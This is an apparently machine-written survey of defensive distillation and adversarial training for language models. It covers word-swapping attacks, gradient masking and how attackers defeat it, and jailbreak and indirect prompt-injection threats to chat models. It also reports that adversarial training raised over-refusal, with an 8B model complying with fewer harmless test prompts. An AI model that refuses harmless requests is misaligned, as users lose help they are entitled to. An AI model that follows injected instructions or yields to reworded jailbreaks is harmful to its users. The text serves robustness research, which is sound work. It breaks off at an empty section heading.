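# Distillation and adversarial training as defences of language models against adversarial inputs

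## Adversarial inputs to text models and how resistance is scored

An adversarial input is one deliberately made or altered to cause a trained model to give a wrong or unwanted output. Adding a single word to a text can be enough. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a small neural network to sort news articles into World, Entertainment, Sports and Business. The network correctly filed a test article about Spain's win over China in Olympic basketball under Sports. When an attack program inserted "Yukos", the name of a Russian oil company, before the phrase "bloody nose", the network filed the article under World, even though the text still included the players, the rebounds and the final score of 83–58.

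Such attacks are older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004. Many later attacks use the model's own error signal to find a harmful change, a technique NIST dates to 2013. Two training methods, distillation and adversarial training, are meant to make a model resistant before it is attacked. Distillation trains one network on the output probabilities of another, while adversarial training trains a model on attacks that its developers compute against it. Both methods came to text from image recognition, where the input is a grid of numbers that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with text.

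### Wrong labels, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The Yukos attack is an evasion attack, meaning that it changes the input to a trained model. Poisoning corrupts the data or the process that produces the model. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), makes the same distinction. It assumes an attacker who may know everything about the trained model but can change only its input.

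An evasion attack on a text model can aim to cause one of several failures, which call for different training data. A classifier can give the wrong label. A jailbreak prompt can get a chat model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A model that reads web pages, documents or the output of other software can follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has hidden in that material and that competes with the user's own. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from an injection that the user types in. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to the flaw behind decades of SQL injection attacks on databases.

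The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection. The hidden instruction in an injection may be harmless in itself ("forward this message"), but the model should not act on it at all. Learning to refuse dangerous requests therefore does not teach a model to ignore an ordinary request from the wrong source.

### Defences before and after the model is built

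In their survey, Yuan and colleagues divide defences into reactive and proactive. Reactive defences are applied after the network has been built. They detect adversarial inputs, clean them before they reach the network, or formally verify the network's properties. Proactive defences make the network more robust before an attack. Here they list network distillation, adversarial (re)training and classifier robustifying, which means redesigning the classifier, for example by combining it with a statistical model that estimates uncertainty.

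The division between proactive and reactive defences is less clear than the table suggests. The survey classes verification as reactive, but Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put a verification bound in the training loss, which makes their use of it proactive. Proactive methods also don't necessarily work on text. Distillation is listed as one, but Soll and colleagues found that it barely hindered their attack. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), most of the research on text has gone into adversarial training.

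### The quantities that training works with

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each token and does all later computation on these vectors. Soll and colleagues' network used whole words as tokens and 300 numbers for each. The model outputs logits, which are raw scores, with one per category in a classifier and one per possible next token in a chat model.

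The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With logits $z_i$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of option $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

In ordinary use, $T=1$. Suppose the basketball article gets a logit of 6 for Sports, 4 for World, and 1 each for Business and Entertainment. At $T=1$, the probabilities are about 87% for Sports, 12% for World, and 0.6% for each of the other two. At $T=20$, the main setting in Soll and colleagues' experiments, they are about 29%, 26%, and 22.5% for each of the other two, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach equality, and as $T$ falls towards zero, the top option's probability approaches 100%.

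A training example normally has a hard label, which assigns all the probability to one answer, such as Sports for a news article. Distillation trains a second network on soft labels, the full set of probabilities produced by a network that has already been trained. The soft label for a Sports article might also give World a small probability and Business almost none, reflecting how much the article resembles each category. Raising the temperature makes these smaller probabilities large enough for the second network to learn from.

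Training on either kind of label uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the target. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number being adjusted, the direction that raises the loss and how fast it rises. Training holds the text fixed and moves the weights (the network's internal parameters) against the gradient to lower the loss. An attacker who has the weights can instead hold them fixed and move the input along the gradient to raise the loss.

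The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from a reference distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which distribution serves as the reference. With natural logarithms, the divergence of a 90/10 split from a 50/50 split is 0.37, while the divergence of a 50/50 split from a 90/10 split is 0.51. Distillation can use KL divergence to pull a student's probabilities towards its teacher's. Adversarial training often uses it to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. For example, in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) keep a retain set of ordinary conversations and penalise the model whenever its answers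 to them drift from those it gave before robustness training.

### The min-max objective

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta).$$

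Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\delta$ for a change to the input. The sum runs over the training examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation set, the set of changes the attacker is assumed able to make. The objective is to find the weights that give the lowest average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

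The inner maximization is an attack on the model, which the outer minimization then trains to resist it. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to a small amount, and they search for the worst change with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside. The outer step then trains the model on the altered image with its original, correct label.

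If the inner maximum is small for an input, no permitted change to that input fools the model, even one made by an attack nobody has thought of yet. But this guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a gradient search finds only a high point, which may not be the highest. Madry and colleagues had some reason to trust the search. They restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of a handful of images, and the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated ones might exist. Their evidence comes from images and doesn't establish that the same holds for sentences.

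### Why text is harder

The perturbation $x+\delta$ cannot be applied directly to text, because one can add 0.01 to the brightness of a pixel but not to the word "team". The loss has a gradient with respect to a word's embedding, but a small step in the direction that raises the loss almost always ends at a point that belongs to no word. Jia and colleagues concluded in 2019 that gradient-based adversarial training from computer vision does not extend to discrete changes such as replacing a word. Later researchers used it by changing the embeddings themselves and training the model to withstand inputs that nobody could type. Hu and colleagues do this in their inner step. Experiments are needed to show whether this training also makes a model resistant to adversarial inputs that can be typed.

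The other difficulty is that a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, in which case the model ought to change its answer, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, therefore require that a valid attack on text not only fool the model but also leave the meaning unchanged, read naturally, and still get the same label from people. Many published attacks don't meet all these conditions. In another of Soll and colleagues' examples, the program replaced "team" with "eventing" in a sentence about a school debate team. A reader would still file the article under Entertainment, but would notice that something was odd.

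One remedy is to specify the permitted changes in advance. Jia and colleagues give each word $x_i$ of a text a set $S(x,i)$ of permitted substitutes, including the word itself. They define the perturbation set as all texts formed by choosing one word from each set. To build the sets, they start with each word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms far apart, then use a language model to remove substitutions that make the text too improbable.

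Even small sets of substitutes can produce a very large number of combinations. If a sentence has ten replaceable words with eight synonyms each, every position has nine options, counting the original word, so the sentence has $9^{10}$ = 3,486,784,401 variants. A classifier that could process a million variants per second would need about an hour to check them all. Film reviews are longer. In the IMDB collection that Jia and colleagues used, the median review has $10^{31}$ variants and the review with the most has $10^{271}$.

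Training on a sample of variants therefore leaves nearly all of them unseen. In Jia and colleagues' tests on IMDB, a classifier with ordinary training had 8% accuracy against adversarially chosen substitutions. Adding altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy only to 35%, while training against a computed bound on the worst variant raised it to 75%. An average over random edits is thus a poor substitute for the max in the objective.

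### What the attacker may change and see

Before any training begins, someone has to fix the perturbation set. Goyal and colleagues group attacks on text by the size of the piece they alter:

- Character edits insert, delete or swap letters. They work well against undefended models, but a spell-checker catches many of them.
- Word edits mostly use synonyms. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation (2019)* covers both this case and the one above with a single requirement: a classifier should keep its prediction under character or synonym substitutions.
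- Sentence-level edits add a passage or paraphrase one. For chat models the usual added passage is a suffix that the attacker optimises and appends to an otherwise unchanged request.

An attacker can also completely reword a request to a chat model. Hu and colleagues note that models which withstand elaborate optimised attacks may still answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in another language.

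A narrow set of attacks is easier to train against, but the resulting claim of resistance covers only those attacks. Soll and colleagues observe that in earlier work, adding attacked examples to the training data sometimes helped against the method that produced them but failed against methods left out of training. A classifier that resists synonym substitutions very well may have no resistance to typing errors.

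The other half of the assumption is what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees everything, including the weights, and so can compute the gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, where the attacker receives only the final answer. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

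An attacker who sees only a model's confidence scores can still construct adversarial inputs. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence falls to find the words that most influence the prediction. It then replaces those words with synonyms, starting with the most influential, until the predicted label changes. Against BERT, a widely used language model, this took an average of 357 queries per news article. An attacker with even less access can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and try the results on the real target, since adversarial inputs often transfer between models.

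Developers always have white-box access to their own model, so they can compute attacks during training that an outsider could not. For the same reason, according to NIST, white-box testing shows how a system performs against the worst case. A good result against an attacker who sees only the model's answers is much weaker evidence of resistance.

### From keeping a label to avoiding an output

Perturbation sets of this kind suit classifiers, which should assign the same label before and after the edit. An edited article about sport, for example, is still about sport. Hu and colleagues call this label invariance and contrast it with output safety, which is what people want from a chat model. A chat model should avoid harmful content whatever the prompt. The prompt is only a trigger, so the attacker need not preserve its meaning, its fluency or its resemblance to an original.

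The min-max objective still applies after this change, but with a different loss. In Hu and colleagues' version, the inner step looks for a perturbation that makes a given harmful reply more likely and a refusal less likely. The outer step updates the weights to reverse both effects, while the KL term limits changes in behaviour on the retain set. The guarantee is much weaker, however, because one cannot list every prompt that might elicit a harmful answer the way one can at least list synonyms for a classifier. A model can be robust around each prompt in its training set and still fail on a request phrased in a way the set doesn't cover.

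### The scores

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack has altered them. On a set of news articles, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. The lower figure is reliable only to the extent that the original labels still fit the altered texts. TextFooler changed 22% of the words in these articles on average, and an automatic measure put their similarity to the originals at 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of BERT's errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of articles whose meaning had changed. Jin and colleagues had people check samples of the altered texts, but only from film reviews and a sentence-reasoning task.

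Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, so the defender wants it low. It can differ from 100% minus accuracy under attack because the two can have different denominators. If only attacks on articles that BERT originally classified correctly count as attempts, TextFooler's success rate in the example is about 87% (81.7 of 94.2).

A chat model's reply has no correct label to compare with, so scoring an attack requires judging whether the reply is harmful. Hu and colleagues scored each reply with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.5 as successful attacks. A different judge or threshold would give different success rates for the same replies.

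Real attackers can try several techniques, so the worst-case attack success rate counts a test case as broken if any of the attacks tried succeeds. Hu and colleagues ran five attacks on each of 100 harmful requests. Against a version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, that they had adversarially trained, the strongest single attack succeeded on 32% of requests. The worst-case rate was 36%, because other attacks succeeded on a few requests where the strongest had failed. The average of the five rates was 10%, which would have made the model look more than three times as safe. Even the worst-case rate is a minimum, since another attack might succeed on more requests.

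A chat model that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero on all these measures but would be useless. A milder form of this problem is over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a collection of prompts built to expose over-refusal, measures how often a model complies when it should. The Llama model complied with 66% of these prompts before adversarial training and 46% after. Hu and colleagues could change this figure by adjusting the weight of the KL term and the number of attack steps in training, but models that complied more were generally less resistant to attack. When they tested which training prompts gave the most protection, they therefore brought the models to equal compliance before comparing attack success rates.

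## Defensive distillation and why its gains did not hold

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a compact network on the output probabilities of a large one, so that a device such as a phone could run it with little loss of accuracy. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the same method to train a second network of the same size as the first, which they expected to be harder to attack. The first results on images were very strong. A year later, two other researchers showed that the attacks had failed for a numerical reason and that the adversarial inputs still existed.

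### The procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary training set with hard labels, dividing its logits by a temperature $T$ well above 1 before the softmax.
2. Run this network over the training set, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities it gives for each example. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same inputs, with the soft labels in place of the hard ones, again at temperature $T$.
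4. Discard the first network and run the second at temperature 1.

The developer can carry out these steps without an attack program. The steps add one training run, and the resulting network runs as fast as before. Papernot and colleagues had decided in advance that a good defence should leave the architecture nearly unchanged, keep the accuracy, and not slow the network down in use.

Their case for soft labels starts from the loss. Write $F_i(X)$ for the probability that the first network gives to class $i$ on input $X$, and $F^d_i(X)$ for the second network's probability. Step 3 minimises

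$$-\sum_i F_i(X)\,\log F^d_i(X),$$

averaged over the training set. With a hard label, only the term for the correct class survives, and training pushes that class towards 100% even when the example is ambiguous. A soft label can instead mark a badly written 7 as 60% a 7 and 40% a 1. Papernot and colleagues argued that a network trained in this way fits its examples less tightly and so behaves better on inputs a little way off from them, which is where adversarial inputs lie.

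The second network's training loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence of its probabilities from the first network's, so the loss is lowest when the two networks agree exactly. A perfectly trained second network would therefore have the same weaknesses as the first. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that real training only approximates the optimum and that in their experiments the second network withstood attack better than the first.

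### Why sensitivity was expected to fall

The other half of the case concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output probability for a small change in each input number. Small entries mean that an attacker must alter the input more to move the output. Write $s_{ij}$ for the rate at which the logit of class $i$ changes with input number $j$, and $\bar{s}_j$ for the average of these rates over all classes, weighted by the classes' probabilities. For a network at temperature $T$, the derivation by Papernot and colleagues then comes to

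$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial X_j}=\frac{F_i}{T}\,(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_j).$$

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" concludes that a higher temperature $T$ shrinks every entry of the Jacobian when the logits are fixed, because $T$ is in the denominator. This does not hold for every increase in temperature. If the logits of two classes differ by 4, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 roughly triples the derivative, because the effect of the flatter probabilities outweighs the division by 2. The division outweighs that effect only at higher temperatures, and at $T=20$ the derivative is about 30% below its value at $T=1$.

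The argument has two larger gaps. First, the deployed network runs at temperature 1, where the formula gives no reduction in sensitivity. Papernot and colleagues suggested that training at high temperature encodes the low sensitivity in the weights, and that it persists when the temperature drops because this changes neither the weights nor the ranking of the classes. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis. Second, the argument keeps the logits fixed as the temperature rises, whereas training adjusts the logits to the temperature.

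### The results on images

The experiments used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck). For each dataset, Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer network with and without distillation. Their attack computes the Jacobian, picks the few pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, sets them to an extreme value, and repeats until the network outputs that class or the attack has altered 112 input values. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

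| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled at $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled at $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled at $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled at $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The last row gives the attack success rates that remained after distillation. Some later surveys misreport them as reductions of 0.5% and 5%, which would make the defence look ineffective from the start. Distillation lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, by at most 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and 1.37 on CIFAR-10, and at some temperatures it improved the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy.

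In hindsight, these results contain several clues to why the gains did not hold. The protection depended on raising the temperature, since distillation at $T=1$ also trains on soft labels but gave almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues also tried a simpler way to soften the labels, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and small targets for the others, and their attack still succeeded 86% of the time on MNIST.

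For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Papernot and colleagues also averaged the size of the gradients that the attack relies on. This average fell below $10^{-40}$ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at $T=100$. They took this as evidence of a smoother network. But they computed in 32-bit numbers, which begin to lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and cannot represent anything positive much below $10^{-45}$, so most of the distilled network's gradients were near the limit of what the arithmetic could represent.

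The distilled CIFAR-10 network's average confidence also rose with temperature, from 71.85% at $T=1$ to 81.06% at $T=20$, by a measure that counts wrong answers as zero. Papernot and colleagues counted this as a further advantage. They wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew of the defence could adapt to it, and they did not expect an arms race.

### How large logits hide the gradient

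Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the cause to the logits. Training rewards confident, correct probabilities, but at $T=100$ every logit is divided by 100 before the softmax. The distilled network therefore has to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence as an ordinary network. After training, the logits are no longer divided, so the softmax receives them at full size. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 in the undistilled network and 482 in the network distilled at $T=100$, though both figures varied widely from image to image.

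In a two-class example, if the correct class leads by a gap $d$ in the logits, its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, which changes with the gap at a rate of $p(1-p)$. A gap of 4 gives $p$ = 98.2% and $p(1-p)$ of about 0.018, which is small but usable. If the gap is 100 times larger, $p(1-p)$ drops to about $10^{-174}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero for every pixel, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

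Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax brings the gap back to 4 and the rate back to 0.018. The division also multiplies the derivative by 1/100, but the enlarged logits respond about 100 times as strongly to each pixel, so the two effects cancel. The Jacobian argument was wrong because it included the factor of $1/T$ but not the growth of the logits by about $T$.

The attacker can do this on a copy of the network. Dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so an image that fools the rescaled copy also fools the original. Defensive distillation is an example of what researchers call gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that leads to adversarial inputs without removing the inputs.

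A second version of Papernot's attack failed for a different reason. It uses derivatives of the logits themselves, which do not vanish, but it treats a change of 10 in any logit as equally important. Moving a logit from −100 to −90 leaves the probability of its class at practically zero, while moving the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the answer. The distilled network's logits are 100 times larger, which magnifies the irrelevant changes as well, so the attack rejects pixels that would have worked. Papernot's group told Carlini and Wagner that they had used probabilities, not logits, against the distilled networks, so the vanishing gradient explains their published rates.

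With the rescaled logits and two minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a network distilled at $T=100$. It altered an average of 36 pixels, or 4.7% of the image, whereas the earlier evaluation had reported that an average change of about 14% was needed. Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had changed the attack with the distilled network in mind. The comparison does, however, rule out the distilled network being much safer.

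### Stronger attacks and a case for the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2016) built three new attacks in a longer paper the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Each attack tries to minimise a different measure of the change to an image: the number of altered pixels, the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, or the largest change to any single pixel. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

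They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. For the new attack that minimises the Euclidean size of the change to the image, the size of the change needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Distillation did force the attacks to make somewhat larger changes to the input. For randomly chosen wrong classes, the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the added value marginal. That seems right for MNIST, but the increase of about 80% on CIFAR-10 is not negligible, even though it stopped no attack.

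The last test used the gradient of an ordinary network instead of the distilled one. It altered each image until the ordinary network scored a wrong class well above every other class. When that margin was wide enough, all the resulting images also fooled the distilled network. Hiding a network's gradient therefore does not stop an attacker who can get one from another network. Distillation did have some effect, since the margin had to be about twice as large as for transfer between two ordinary networks.

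The method's inventors continued to defend it at first. In a short July report, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested it against the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, this attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at $T=100$.

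Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method still failed after they rescaled the logits, and they wrote that they could not explain why. A gradient that rounds to zero has no sign, so the attack would be expected to fail at first but recover after rescaling. The result is interesting for theory but offers a defender little reassurance, because the method takes a single step and its designers built it for speed. If a defence stops this attack but not slower ones, an attacker with more time can still succeed.

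Papernot and McDaniel then revised the procedure in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They ran the first network several times on each training example with random variation inside the network, measured its uncertainty, and combined this with the correct label to make a new target for the second network. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), they still saw the method's main advantage as sparing the defender the work of generating adversarial inputs.

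By 2019, more attacks were known to defeat the original version of defensive distillation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, names a variant of Papernot's pixel attack, Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and attacks made through a substitute model. Overviews still included the method. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the efforts to overcome adversarial attacks, and also treats gradient masking as a defence in its own right.

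### The test on text

The image results left open whether defensive distillation might still help text classifiers. An attacker who can only swap words has fewer options than one who can adjust every pixel, so a small increase in difficulty might matter more. Soll and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network that has a single convolutional layer. The network slides windows of three, four and five words along the text and keeps the strongest response of each pattern detector. Its embeddings came from word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, and which was trained on a large collection of Google News articles.

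They used 16,000 AG News articles for training and 1,600 for testing, in the four categories already described. They also used Amazon film reviews, 4,000 for training and 400 for testing, which the network had to classify as good (four stars or more) or bad (two or fewer). The second network's loss was weighted 90% on soft labels and 10% on hard labels.

Samanta and Mehta's attack uses the gradient to rank the words of a text by their influence on the prediction, then goes through them from most to least influential. If a word is an adverb, the attack deletes it. Otherwise it inserts or substitutes a word of a suitable part of speech, drawn from synonyms, common misspellings and words that occur in only one category of the training texts.

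| | No distillation | $T=10$ | $T=20$ | $T=30$ | $T=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AG News | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy, Amazon | 88.5% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% |
| Attack success, AG News | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Attack success, Amazon | 98.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| Mean edits, AG News | 3.52 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
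| Mean edits, Amazon | 14.76 | 19.29 | 18.39 | 18.47 | 17.31 |
| Transfer success, AG News | 36.9% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| Transfer success, Amazon | 25.0% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |

The best result is a fall of 2.3 percentage points in attack success, on the Amazon reviews at $T=10$, but accuracy on unattacked reviews also falls by 8.7 points. Soll and colleagues describe the distilled networks as slightly worse, which fits the AG News results. On Amazon, accuracy falls by 6 to 10.5 points, or 24 to 42 more mistakes in 400 reviews, and no reduction in attack success in the table is large enough to justify that loss.

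The number of edits rose by 12% to 31%, mostly because a few texts needed very many edits. The median stayed at two for AG News and rose from three to four for Amazon, and the most common number of edits was one in every setting. The largest increases came at the lowest temperature, the reverse of the pattern on images.

For the transfer rows, Soll and colleagues took texts that had fooled the undistilled network and gave them to the distilled ones, counting only those whose original version the distilled network classified correctly. As a baseline, they gave the same texts to newly trained undistilled networks. Distillation lowered the transfer rate by three to five points in most cases, but at $T=30$ on Amazon the rate was slightly higher than the baseline. They concluded that distillation does not prevent transfer.

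### Why a word-swapping attack might not notice

Soll and colleagues hypothesise that the defence failed because of how the text attack uses the gradient. An image attack adds the gradient, or something derived from it, to the input, whereas the text attack uses it only to decide which word to try first, so the exact values do not matter. They cite Carlini and Wagner's success in restoring the gradient as support.

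The two-class formula supports part of the idea. For any number in any word's embedding, the derivative of $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the gap $d$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every word in the text, so shrinking it scales all the derivatives equally and leaves the words' ranking unchanged. If distillation at $T=20$ enlarges a gap of 4 to 80, $p(1-p)$ is about $2\times10^{-35}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can still store, so the attack can still rank the words.

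At $T=40$, however, the gap would be 160 and the factor about $10^{-70}$, which rounds to zero, so all the words would tie and the ranking would be lost. Yet among the distilled networks, the attack needed the fewest edits at $T=40$, where one would expect it to need many more.

A difference in procedure may account for this. Soll and colleagues say they trained the first network "as usual" and introduced the temperature when they computed the soft labels, whereas Papernot and colleagues trained the first network at the high temperature too. If "as usual" means temperature 1, the first network had logits of ordinary size, and its soft labels at $T=20$ were nearly flat, like the 29%, 26%, 22.5% and 22.5% of the basketball article. A second network that matches those labels at $T=20$ also ends up with logits of ordinary size, and only the 10% of the loss that comes from hard labels pushes them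 higher. If so, there was little masking for the attack to get around, and the experiment was a milder test of defensive distillation than the paper's title suggests. Measuring the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did, would show whether this explanation is right.

The experiment covers one small network, one attack and two modest data sets. One successful attack is enough to show that distillation gave these classifiers no useful protection, and this one succeeded 96% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence for the explanation, or about what would happen with a larger network or a different attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey from 2019, describes a test on other discrete data in which adversarial training was more effective than high-temperature distillation.

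### Rescaled logits in transformers

Later work on transformers, the architecture of BERT and of today's chat models, shows that masking can hinder word-swapping attacks after all. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, in the ordinary way, without distillation, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When running the model, they divided its logits by a number far below 1. This only enlarges the logits, much as defensive distillation does. Every prediction stays the same, so accuracy on unaltered reviews stays at 88.96%.

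Yet the model looked far more resistant. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under attack by TextFooler, and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, which alters characters. Accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 37.7% under BAE, which takes its replacement words from BERT. Results were broadly similar for RoBERTa and BERT, and on data sets of news articles and tweets.

TextFooler can rank words only if deleting them changes the model's confidence. In the unmodified model, average confidence was 97.1% on clean reviews and 86.0% on reviews altered by a similar word-swapping attack. After the rescaling, the averages were 99.98% and 99.95%. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the attack had almost no differences left to rank words by, even though a ranking does in principle survive a change of scale, as Soll and colleagues supposed.

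The attacker can again undo the change of scale. They collect some labelled texts, choose the temperature at which the model's confidence best matches its accuracy on them, attack the rescaled copy, and submit the resulting texts to the original model. Accuracy under TextFooler returned to its original value of 17.8%, and under DeepWordBug it fell to 21.6%. The adjustment requires access to the logits. It is the text counterpart of Carlini and Wagner's division by $T$, except that the attacker has to estimate the right value instead of knowing it.

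Raina and colleagues also found that training can unintentionally make a text classifier overconfident. Some training methods rescale every weight update to a fixed length. When the researchers added this step to ordinary training, the model's average confidence rose to 99.96% and its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 47.2%. After recalibration, that accuracy was 18.8%.

Training at a high temperature, one part of the original method, did somewhat better on its own. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa at $T=200$ on ordinary hard labels, with no second network, and recalibrated it before every attack so that masking could not inflate the score. Compared with the same training at temperature 1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, with an error margin of 4.6 points, and under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2%. The model still misclassified nearly three in four reviews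 after TextFooler's attack, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. Raina and colleagues suggest that a high training temperature forces the network to push the classes further apart, and that rescaling the logits cannot undo this because the change is in the weights. Papernot and colleagues had hoped for a similar effect in 2015. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to later work, and since they used no soft labels, their result is evidence for high-temperature training, not for distillation.

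## Adversarial training of text classifiers

Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels, whereas distillation and high-temperature training use no attacked inputs. With text, the attack can edit words and characters, producing inputs that a real attacker could send. It can also shift the embeddings, which is much faster but produces inputs that nobody could type. Training on shifted embeddings has nonetheless given some of the best results against word-swapping attacks.

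### Training on edited texts

The word-edit version has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Run an attack such as TextFooler on the training texts, looking for permitted edits that change the predicted label.
3. Add the edited texts to the training data, each with the label of its original.
4. Train the classifier on the enlarged data.

A developer who stops here has done adversarial data augmentation. But the edited texts exploit the weaknesses of the old classifier, and the new one may have others. The developer can therefore return to step 2 and attack the new classifier, as often as the budget allows. Repeating the attack brings training closer to the min-max objective, in which the inner step always attacks the current weights. Much of the later research uses the software framework from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which provides 16 attacks,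 as well as modules for both kinds of training.

The search in step 2 is slow. Jia and colleagues ran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of 60 altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones for 40 rounds. The attack took more than three hours on 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that rate, one pass over the 25,000 training reviews would take more than three days, so they ruled out adversarial training.

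A faster attack makes adversarial training practical, but it may also miss the worst edits. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work on character edits in which limited computation allowed only a quick heuristic attack during training, and a more computationally intensive search still fooled the resulting models. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports better results with A2T, a training method built around a word-substitution attack designed for speed. Models trained with A2T became more resistant to several published attacks, and some were also more accurate on ordinary text.

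### Training on perturbed embeddings

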